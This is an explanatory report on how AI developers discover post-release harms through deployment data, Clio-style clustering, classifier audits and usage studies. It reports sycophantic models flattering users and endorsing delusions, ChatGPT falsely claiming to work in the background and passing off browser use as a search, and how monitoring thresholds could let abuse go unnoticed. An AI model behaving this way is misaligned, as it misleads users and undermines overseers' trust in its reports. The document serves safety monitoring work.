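# Discovering unanticipated AI harms from deployment data and user reports

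## Why some AI harms are found only after release

AI companies test models before release, but people then use them in ways, and for lengths of time, that no test reproduces. Some of the resulting harm comes to light only through deployment data (the conversations, ratings, safety flags and account activity that a released product generates) or through complaints, statements from people who never used the product, news reports and lawsuits.

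In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive acts. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, could see by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began withdrawing the update on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a release process that had run more or less as designed. The model scored well on the standard test sets. A small number of users had tried it in an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on live users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the test scores and A/B results were good. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense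 of accuracy or the user's interests.

OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance on the model. But the company had no test for these problems that could stop a launch.

### What testing before release can find

Before release, developers look for harms mainly through benchmarks and red-teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. In red-teaming, people or automated attackers probe a model with adversarial prompts to draw out unsafe replies. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper on Anthropic's system for finding patterns in conversations, says that both methods "can only test for issues we think to look for." *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) explains that every benchmark fixes a list of harms, attack types and contexts, and that no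 score on that benchmark can show whether the list matches the harms that occur in use. Automated attackers now beat human red teams on several benchmarks, but they search the same list faster without adding new harms to it.

Rarity is a separate difficulty, and here the limit is a matter of arithmetic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean test result should shift a tester's beliefs. Suppose the tester wants to distinguish a model that gives a harmful reply to 1 prompt in 1,000 from a model half as bad. The tester runs 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, and sees no harmful reply. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that result under the worse model divided by its probability under the better one, is

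((1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005))^520 ≈ 0.77.

A ratio of 1 would be no evidence. A tester who started at even odds would still put the chance of having the worse model at about 44%. It takes 458 clean prompts to cut those odds tenfold if the harm rate is 1 in 100, and about 4,600 if it is 1 in 1,000. If the rate is below roughly 1 in 72,000, even 100,000 clean prompts won't halve the odds. At a rate of 1 in 72,000, a product that sends 100 million replies a day would send about 1,400 harmful ones daily.

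Kaur does not conclude that benchmarks are worthless. By the same formula, if the harm rate is 1 in 100, a clean run of 520 prompts cuts the odds that a model is unsafe nearly fourteenfold. Skilled red-teaming can do better. In Kaur's illustration, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, and one failed attempt provides as much evidence as some 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. But testers have to know which failure to target. The benchmark calculation also does not cover whether the test prompts resemble what users will type, which Kaur treats as a further condition.

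OpenAI has since found a way to meet part of that condition, described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The method takes recent conversations, deletes the old model's last reply and has the candidate model write a new one. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the median forecast of how often a bad behavior would occur was off by a factor of 1.5. The method would also have exposed a failure that nobody had listed, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this to the user as a search. But it cannot measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it simulates only one reply at a time. It also needs conversations from a product already in use, and these don't include new uses that arrive with a new model.

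### What use reveals

The people who use a released product often differ from those who tested it. Benchmark authors write mostly in English and work in a few jurisdictions, and according to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, the harms they miss are concentrated in other languages and in non-Western settings. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for evaluating models across the human lifespan, notes that a jump in session length may reflect healthy engagement in adults but a dependent attachment to the chatbot in adolescents. An average over all users hides this difference. Uses also change over time. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year earlier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that such diversity makes it very difficult to design tests that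 anticipate every failure.

Conversations also run far longer than tests do. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent but, many messages later, give an answer that violates its safeguards. In the Microsoft study *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out that an affectionate or flattering reply may be benign on its own but harmful as part of a repeated or escalating pattern. When they applied their detectors to a set of multi-turn conversations, behaviors such as claiming consciousness or encouraging attachment persisted across neighboring replies far more often than expected by chance. But the test scenarios they generated to train those detectors ran for at most six turns, while some of the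 people whose suicides have led to news coverage and lawsuits had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot.

Some effects never appear in the conversation log because they happen after it ends. A user may sleep less, drop friends, lose a skill or act on bad advice. Akpinar and colleagues measure the model's behavior because the product's records lack the information needed to measure harm to the user. Sometimes the person harmed is not a user. One behavior they list is helping a user monitor someone else without permission, and the person being monitored has no chat to report.

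*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for measuring AI systems after release as well as before it. Even in familiar uses, the report adds, a model can answer the same input differently on different occasions, so passing a test once does not guarantee that it will pass again.

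### Four questions about a reported harm

A harm usually first appears as a signal, an observation that suggests a product may cause harm, made before anyone has established the cause or the frequency. A signal raises four questions that public argument about AI tends to confuse: whether the harm has happened, how often it happens, whether the product caused it, and whether it is a new type of harm.

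One well-documented case shows that a harm has happened, but not how prevalent it is. Prevalence is the share of users, conversations or messages in which something occurs during a stated period, and a collection of reports doesn't include the total needed to calculate that share. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count of incidents mixes together people's willingness to report, the amount of use, and the harm per use. The paper's search of a public incident database for chatbots that encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individual cases, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts covering many people. The sixfold rise could come from worse products, more users or more press attention.

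Showing that a chatbot caused harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. People in distress seek out chatbots, so heavy users would likely show distress whether the chatbot had no effect or made matters worse.

Whether a harm is new depends partly on whether institutions have a harm category for it, meaning a named type of harm that developers, researchers or regulators test for, count or regulate. Researchers can be familiar with a harm that is still missing from the categories a developer uses to decide whether to launch a model, as happened with sycophancy at OpenAI.

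The GPT-4o episode shows how much the answers to these questions can differ. The behavior certainly happened, but OpenAI's account gives no figure for how many conversations it affected. The update caused the change in the model's behavior, but whether that behavior then injured anyone is a separate causal question and much harder to answer. This type of behavior was not new, although OpenAI added tests for it to its launch process only after the episode.

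Evidence that bears on these questions is scattered. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) groups it into data on how companies integrate and use a model, data on the use of particular applications, and data on impacts and incidents. A finer division shows who controls which evidence and includes third parties, who neither use nor develop a product but are affected by it or can observe its effects.

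| Evidence | Who holds it | Whom it covers | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs and safety flags | The developer | Users of one product | Whether a model behavior happened, and how often; hints of new types |
| Ratings and complaints | The developer; consumer agencies | Users who noticed a problem and reported it | Whether it happened |
| Public and donated conversations | Outside researchers | People who shared their chats | Whether it happened; new types; frequency within the sample only |
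| Social media posts | Platforms; often anyone who searches | People who post publicly | Hints of new types; whether it happened, after checking |
| News investigations | Reporters | People whom reporters find, often severe cases | Whether it happened; new types |
| Lawsuits | Courts and the parties | People able to sue, often over severe harm | Whether it happened; at best, cause in one case |
| Third-party records | Schools, clinics, affected individuals | Non-users, and users' lives outside the chat | Whether it happened; sometimes how often |
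| Controlled experiments | Researchers | Recruited participants | Cause, for effects common enough to appear |

### The comparison with drug safety

Medicine has dealt with the same problem for decades, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats medicine's reporting systems as a model for AI. Drug makers also test their products on far fewer people than later use them. According to *Step 3*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the final trials before approval involve 300 to 3,000 participants and last one to four years. If a side effect occurs in 1 patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that no one in a trial of 3,000 will have it. Trials also leave out many of the people who later take the drug. Omachonu, Uzuh and colleagues (2026) recount in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* that, of 222 new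 treatments the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 71 were later withdrawn or given a prominent new warning or a safety notice, at a median of 4.2 years after approval.

After a drug is approved, regulators collect reports of suspected side effects. Patients and clinicians may submit them voluntarily, and manufacturers must forward any they receive. The FDA's database held more than 21 million reports by the end of 2020, but it can't be used to work out how common a side effect is, because most cases are never reported. Omachonu and colleagues cite a review of 37 studies in which a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. Analysts therefore check whether an event makes up a larger share of reports about one drug than of reports about others. For esketamine, a nasal spray for depression, the reporting odds for suicidal ideation were 24 times those for other drugs in the database, and completed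 suicide was also reported disproportionately often. But the patients had depression that had resisted earlier treatment, so their risk was already high. When researchers compared esketamine with another antidepressant instead, the signal for suicidal ideation remained, but the one for completed suicide disappeared.

The FDA uses insurance claims and health records to estimate how often a harm occurs, because they also count the patients who took a drug and were not harmed. It may need a randomized trial to learn whether the drug caused the harm. For example, reports alone could not show whether antidepressants were causing suicidal thinking in young people, since depression itself produces the same symptom. Pooled data from 24 placebo-controlled trials with more than 4,400 young patients provided the answer. Suicidal thinking or behavior appeared in 4% of those on the drugs and 2% of those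 on placebo.

This sequence of trials, reports and studies with a denominator carries over to AI fairly well, but the details of a report do not. *FDA's Role in Postmarketing Drug Safety Surveillance*, a set of training slides by Kim, an FDA safety evaluator, includes an example of a good report. A man with normal blood tests starts a drug at 500 mg a day. Fourteen days later he is in the emergency room with a platelet count of 7,000 (the normal range starts at 150,000). Five days after he stops the drug, his blood is back to normal. The report has a fixed product, a dose, a diagnosis and a recovery after the drug was stopped.

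A user's report of harm from a chatbot may not include the model version, a measure of dose or a test result that confirms the harm. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year, and it did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A user who complained in May about a conversation on April 26 was describing a version that OpenAI had already withdrawn, and might not have known it. Dose could mean messages, hours or one particular reply, and the content differs for every user because the user helps to write it. No blood test confirms dependence on a chatbot or a false belief that it encouraged. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* argues that monitoring methods borrowed from medicine need adapting to models that change continuously and respond to the dialogue.

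AI developers can observe how their products are used more directly than drug makers can. A developer's logs can record each exchange, including the many in which nothing went wrong, whereas a drug company does not see patients take their pills. A developer can also replay an old conversation through a different model and compare the replies, as OpenAI now does before a release. This tests whether changing the model changed the reply, but finding out whether it changed what happened to the user requires information from outside the log.

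## Grouping conversations to find patterns nobody looked for

A developer's logs hold far more conversations than its staff could read, and searching them for a known harm finds only that harm. Clustering gets around both problems by grouping conversations with similar content, without fixing the groups in advance. An analyst can then read a list of groups and may notice one that nobody had thought to search for.

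Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", groups conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to find patterns nobody looked for. In December 2024, Tamkin and colleagues described the models it uses, most of its settings and many of its prompts.

Suppose a woman in Leeds gives Claude old text messages from her late husband, Martin, and asks it to reply as he would have. Over 40 exchanges she tells "Martin" about the garden and their son's wedding, and asks whether to sell the house. Nobody at the developer has considered this use, so no test covers it.

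### From a conversation to a cluster

Clio starts from a random sample. Analysts can sample whole conversations, which gives each the same chance of selection, or sample individual replies and then keep one per conversation, which makes a chat with 40 replies about 40 times as likely to be included as a chat with one. Sampling replies suits a search for harms that build up over long conversations.

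Clio then extracts several attributes, or "facets", from each conversation. Software counts the simple ones, such as the number of turns. For the others, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, reads the chat and answers a question about it in at most two sentences. If the question is what the user's overall request was, the model might write that the user wanted the assistant to role-play as a deceased spouse, using old messages as a guide to tone. The prompt forbids proper nouns, so the summary leaves out Martin and Leeds, and it may also leave out the question about the house. Reviewers compared 200 summaries with the original conversations and judged 96% accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long chats omitted some of the user's requests.

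A second model converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. We can treat each embedding as a point, and summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, so their points lie close together. The widow's summary would fall near one about imitating a dead mother, farther from one about writing a eulogy, and much farther from one about fixing a spreadsheet.

An algorithm called k-means then forms the groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, which can be many thousands. The algorithm places k centers among the points, assigns each point to its nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. It puts every conversation in a group, even if nothing else in the sample resembles it. Anthropic keeps its exact values of k secret because someone running a network of abusive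 accounts could use them to estimate how much activity would escape notice.

A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each cluster. It receives 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest summaries from outside it, then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words. The outside examples make it more likely to choose a specific name, such as "Role-play as deceased relatives using their old messages", than a vague one like "Provide emotional support". In ordinary runs, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or accounts, one of several privacy protections.

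A list of thousands of clusters is still too long to read, so Claude arranges them in a hierarchy. It takes about 40 neighboring clusters at a time and proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best parent, and renames the parents to fit what they now contain. From one level to the next, the number of clusters shrinks by a constant ratio,

(number at the top ÷ number at the base)^(1/(L − 1)),

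where L is the number of levels. With 1,000 clusters at the base, 10 at the top and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2) = 0.1, which gives 1,000, then 100, then 10. The widow's cluster might end up under "Cope with grief and loss". It might equally end up under games and fiction, where an analyst interested in bereavement would be less likely to come across it.

Finally, the analyst explores the clusters as a tree or a two-dimensional map, and can color them by another facet or look at how they change over time. Coloring by number of turns might reveal that role-play with dead relatives goes on much longer than other role-play. That would only be a signal, because the cluster's name and size can't show whether these users found comfort or stopped seeing their friends.

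The groups are not fixed in advance, but the question used to summarize each conversation is, and it determines which conversations are grouped together. Summaries of what users asked for will group unusual requests, but not necessarily unusual replies. For example, the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o would have been scattered across clusters about business plans, breakups and medication. An analyst could add a question about how the assistant responds to the user's ideas, but would need some reason to ask it.

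### Accuracy and cost

To test the whole pipeline, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio summarized and clustered them without the topic labels, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from about 93% in Georgian to 95% in English. On a second set covering 18 worrying topics, such as drug manufacture and dangerous home medical procedures, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attributed part of that drop to overlap between the topics and to Claude's evasiveness about such material. The evasiveness also made the test conversations worse.

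These results are good for a survey of common uses, but they are weaker evidence about finding unexpected ones, because each topic made up about 5% of the main test set and Clio had the list of topics for the last step. The test didn't measure how often a small, unfamiliar group of conversations forms its own cluster.

The estimated cost was $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, including $45 for the summaries. At that rate, five million conversations would cost about $2,440, which is not much of an obstacle for a large developer. Both figures assume conversations of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so very long chats would cost more.

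### What Anthropic found with Clio

For safety investigations, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum cluster size, and a small authorized team can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues report that in late September 2024 one such investigation exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. A large cluster consisted of requests from many different accounts for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule, and someone reviewing them one at a time would not have noticed the repetition that revealed the abuse.

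The team also found many accounts using the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and several accounts whose owners were reselling access to Claude. It banned the accounts in all three cases. The wording in several of these schemes varied enough to get past a simple text search, but the summaries were still close together because the requests meant the same thing.

Anthropic has also used Clio when it expected surprises. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and it clustered conversations in which Claude did so. Tamkin and colleagues write that the results helped the company refine its safeguards and act against some accounts, but they don't name a new type of harm. Before the US election that November, a model picked out conversations even loosely related to American politics or voting, and Clio clustered them. Most of the election activity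 that Anthropic then removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already banned.

The published cases therefore show that clustering can catch known kinds of abuse in forms that other tools miss. None is a clear example of a harm that had no category before Clio found it. Anthropic may have left some findings out, since it says it chose the cases as illustrations.

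Tamkin and colleagues also used the clusters to check the company's classifiers, the models that label a conversation as, for instance, breaking or not breaking a rule. Claude scored each of 500,000 randomly sampled conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was. The researchers then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so either measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² ≈ 0.50), and the interesting clusters were those where the two disagreed.

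A high concern score with few flags pointed to content that the classifiers were missing. They often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. A low concern score with many flags pointed to false alarms. The classifiers had flagged job seekers for pasting in résumés full of personal details, and Dungeons & Dragons players for discussing how much damage a monster could do.

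This comparison treats Claude's concern score as correct. The score closely tracked human ratings on 200 conversations (rank correlation 0.84). But if a harmful conversation scores low and the classifiers don't flag it either, there is no disagreement to notice. The scoring prompt's examples are explicit threats of violence for a 5 and a friendly chat about favorite books for a 1. The widow's conversation would probably score low, and no classifier would have a rule against it, so her cluster would look like the many where nothing is wrong.

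### How rare is too rare

Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 involves role-play as a dead spouse. A sample of one million, the size Anthropic used for its general survey of Claude's uses, would contain about 10. Now assume that Clio discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, the example given in *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output. To contain 50 such conversations on average, the sample must have

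50 × 100,000 = 5,000,000 conversations.

Even a sample of five million has only about a one-in-two chance of containing 50 or more of these conversations, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 6.2 million. Both figures assume that k-means puts all of them in the same cluster. The real minimum may also be much higher than 50. When Tamkin and colleagues released the system, the programmer Simon Willison reported a goal of at least 1,000 users behind every cluster. If each user had one such conversation, that would take a sample of 100 million.

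Dropping the minimum, as Anthropic does in safety investigations, doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose 10 of these conversations fall into a cluster of 1,000 that consists mostly of other family role-play. The model that names the cluster receives 50 random summaries from it, and there is about a 60% chance that none of the 10 is included. Even if one or two are, the model is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries. The analyst would see "Role-play as family members" and look no further. A larger k would produce smaller clusters, but the analyst would have more of them to search.

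Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding rare but very serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also note that it can't establish a user's intent, since people may misstate their purpose or divide a harmful task among several models. It covers only the chat, so it misses the effects on people's lives. It can't prove that a behavior is absent, because errors in the pipeline or deliberate evasion could hide it. The published results also exclude Anthropic's business customers, whose uses may differ. For these reasons, Tamkin and colleagues treat a cluster as a lead to investigate, and Anthropic does not automatically ban accounts based on one.

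### What developers have built since

Some harms involve one user doing something harmless many times. A request to click a button on a web page could come from someone testing software or from a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Anthropic system, meant to tell these apart. It summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries, usually for one user at a time. The resulting report rates the potential harm and cites particular interactions, which staff can open and check. Human raters found 96% of the first-stage summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge harm.

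This system can raise an alarm over a single user, so it avoids the problem of cluster size. The model's instructions are to flag a list of known harms and anything else that looks harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover. This was more an omission from the list than a new type of harm, but it shows that the open-ended instruction has some effect. Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behavior that Sumers and colleagues report was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

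OpenAI has tried grouping conversations by what the model did wrong. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to assess whether ChatGPT's behavior could explain the change. Later steps clustered these diagnoses. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

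In one case, ChatGPT kept promising to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times, so the user waited for hours. In another, it ended almost every message, eight in a row, by asking the same question instead of doing the task. Clustering by diagnosis can group the first conversation with other false promises on any topic, whereas clustering by topic would have grouped it by what the user wanted made.

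As a check, Sheahan compared the diagnoses for three models and found that they matched differences users had already noticed, including complaints that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o. More capable models were also better at finding genuine problems without raising false alarms, as measured against human experts' labels. Most of this evidence concerns failures that people could recognize once someone pointed them out.

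The method depends on the user becoming unhappy, so it is poorly suited to finding sycophancy. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the flattering version of GPT-4o, and a pleased user shows no unhappiness to detect. The method can also miss harm to other people. In one of Sheahan's examples, a possible romance scam, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card. The method found the conversation only because the pleas for money in the user's draft read like the user's own distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch."

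OpenAI replays old conversations through a new model, which allows a similar search before release. The only new type of misbehavior the company identified in the ChatGPT traffic it studied was the disguised use of a browser as a calculator, which such a search would have exposed. But if a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing at least one case.

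Anthropic has kept extending Clio. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) used it to sort conversations into a fixed list of occupational tasks, an approach better suited to counting known uses than to discovering new ones. Outside Anthropic, *Urania* (2025) presents a way to summarize chatbot use with a formal privacy guarantee for each conversation, but the guarantee does not yet cover a user's many conversations taken together.

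In 2026 Anthropic let outsiders use the tool, by then renamed Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and groups at Stanford and Oxford each wrote their own questions and received grouped answers for about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found that in more than half of its sample, people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. The finding shows where the model's mistakes could matter, though it doesn't show harm.

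The pilot also showed that a question can easily distort the result. Anthropic's own researchers revise their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups had to practice on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude users' conversations. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody doing this research can read the underlying conversations. Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford group because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had spoiled it.

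Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns in particular about questions that require the model to name a problem in every conversation. The model will name one, however trivial, and the clusters will then exaggerate how often things go wrong. If asked what was unhealthy about the widow's conversation, the model would find something even if the conversation had helped her. The remedy is to allow the answer "nothing notable", or to cluster only conversations that a separate classifier has already flagged. The prompt that names the clusters also adds bias, because it tells the model to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behavior. An alarming cluster name is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked the conversations in that cluster.

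Outside privacy testers could not identify any users from the pilot's results, but they linked one cluster to a popular piece of open-source software. In response, Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster in future studies. This will make the results safer to share, but it will also make rare patterns harder to find.

In October 2026, Anthropic studied elections again for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, analyzing 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Requests that broke the company's election rules made up about 0.002%. At that rate, a sample of 250,000 would contain about five such conversations, and it would take a sample of 2.5 million to expect a cluster of 50.

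## What developers' studies of chatbot use have revealed

Developers also use their logs to count ordinary uses. These counts can reveal a use that nobody has tested, although they don't identify harm. If many people ask a chatbot about their symptoms and its developer has never checked its medical advice, the developer should do so whether or not the advice has hurt anyone. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published large studies of this kind since 2025.

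### Personal use and health questions

Much of the early research on chatbots dealt with productivity at work, but *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that most messages had nothing to do with work. OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming used models to classify messages that consumers sent between May 2024 and July 2025. Over that period, the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70%. The sample was 1.5 million conversations, according to OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*. About 49% of messages asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% did neither, usually because the user was reflecting, exploring or playing.

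OpenAI has since turned the study into a regular data release called Signals. One report in the series, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), found that after six months, new users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. People can therefore start using a model in ways its developer didn't test, even if the model stays the same.

In *It's About Time*, Microsoft researchers (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classified 37.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Copilot, from January to September 2025, excluding business and school accounts. Health and fitness was the top topic on phones at every hour of the day, while work was the top topic on computers during office hours. Relationship conversations jumped on Valentine's Day, and Costa-Gomes told IBM in an interview that the spike was far bigger than expected. The paper ranks topics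 without giving their shares, so readers can't tell whether health made up 5% of phone use or 30%.

The health result prompted a second study, according to *Health Check* (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah). That study, *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), analyzed more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026. Nearly one in five concerned the symptoms or condition of a particular person, and one in seven of those were about someone other than the user, such as a child or an aging parent. Questions about symptoms and emotional health increased in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed.

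These details suggest situations worth testing. A parent asking about a feverish baby at 2 a.m. may leave out something a nurse would ask about, and the baby can't correct the account. The share of personal questions is probably higher than one in five, because the classifier put ambiguous cases under general information. For example, someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be curious or may be taking it. The study covers what people asked but doesn't assess the answers, and Microsoft could not see whether anyone then went to a doctor.

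### Emotional support and companionship

Chatterji and colleagues found little use of ChatGPT for emotional support in its own data, although research based on online forum posts had reported a shift toward using chatbots this way. According to a United Nations University article, the study found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection and 0.4% were for games and role-play. The article lists the idea of AI as "our therapist and companion" among the myths it says the study dispelled.

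Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reached a similar figure with a different method. The company started with about 4.5 million conversations from free and individual paid accounts and removed those in which people were writing stories or other content. It then kept conversations in which people sought interpersonal advice, coaching, counseling, companionship or romantic role-play for emotional reasons. These made up 2.9% of the total, and companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%.

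Longer conversations that began as counseling or coaching sometimes turned into companionship, which the person had not originally sought. This finding matters more for safety than the low total, because a test that begins with a lonely user asking for a friend would miss attachment that develops this way.

Anthropic also found that Claude resisted the user in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations and that users' language became slightly more positive during these conversations. The company called the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring, but it is weak evidence of safety. People often open with their problem and then discuss it more calmly, and a user whose mistaken beliefs Claude has just endorsed may also sound happier. The study did not cover delusions or extreme use, and it could not examine dependence because it didn't follow individual users.

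In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed individual users. They ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to detect signs such as loneliness, affection or the chatbot's use of pet names, concentrating on heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most of about 6,000 such users triggered a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. The top tenth triggered it regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

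The same team ran a four-week randomized trial, which 981 of 2,539 recruits completed. The researchers assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, practical or open-ended conversations. After adjustment for time spent, people in the voice groups reported less loneliness and dependence than those using text, although the researchers had suspected that voice would draw people into more emotional use. Across all groups, participants were less lonely at the end of the month but also socialized less with other people.

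Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to socialize less. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may simply have talked to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether ChatGPT caused the average changes over the month. Although the study did not establish that heavy use harms people, it gave developers good reason to monitor their heaviest users.

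### Personal decisions and the model's replies

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) drew on a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found that in about 6% of them the user asked what to do in their own life. Health, careers, relationships and money accounted for three-quarters of these. Some users asked about medication doses, infant care or immigration. Some told Claude they had turned to it because they could not reach or afford a professional, so nobody was likely to catch a bad answer they received.

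This study also used a classifier to grade Claude's replies. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In relationship conversations, sycophantic replies included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing one side, and helping a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Although the rate was higher for spirituality, relationship advice was much more common and accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic conversations (0.12 × 0.25 ÷ 0.09 ≈ 0.33).

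Claude's sycophancy rate was 18% when people pushed back against its answer and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic used these patterns to create artificial training conversations. Its next model, Opus 4.7, had half the sycophancy rate of its predecessor when continuing conversations about relationships in which Claude had previously been sycophantic. Other parts of the training had also changed, so the company could not say how much of the improvement came from the new data.

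*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions, examined potential harms that the company's 2025 study of emotional use had left out. It assessed 1.5 million Claude conversations for the potential to lead users to false beliefs, moral judgments that were not their own, or actions they might regret. A severe risk of false beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. In some of these, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with replies such as "CONFIRMED". In other conversations, it wrote complete romantic messages for users and said when to send them, over 50 or more exchanges. Some users who had sent such messages later expressed regret, and the phrase "it wasn't me" recurred.

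Users gave the riskier conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average, which is a problem for developers that train on ratings. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies sometimes preferred the riskier reply. Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users submitted as feedback. This does not show that Claude got worse, because the mix of people submitting feedback may have changed over that year.

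### Why the companionship figures differ

The published figures range from less than 0.5% to 20% or more. The highest comes from a study done outside the companies, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which examined 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

| Study | Share reported | What it counted | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.9%, plus 0.4% for games and role-play | One message from each sampled ChatGPT conversation | Relationships and personal reflection |
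| Anthropic, 2025 | 2.9%; under 0.5% for companionship and role-play | Claude conversations | Advice, coaching, counseling, companionship and romantic role-play |
| Anthropic, 2026 | About 6% | One Claude conversation per user | Any request for guidance on the user's own life, including money and careers |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) | A fifth or more, after three years of growth | Donated ChatGPT conversations | Expressive use, typically a personal disclosure attached to a request |

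A category's share of chatbot use can change severalfold depending on whether researchers count conversations or messages. Suppose that 5 of 100 conversations are companionship chats of 60 messages each, and the other 95 are practical tasks of 6 messages each. Companionship then makes up 5% of conversations but 34% of messages (300 of 870). Chatterji and colleagues picked one message from each conversation, so long chats counted no more than short ones. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that Signals instead samples all messages equally, which changed some of the reported shares.

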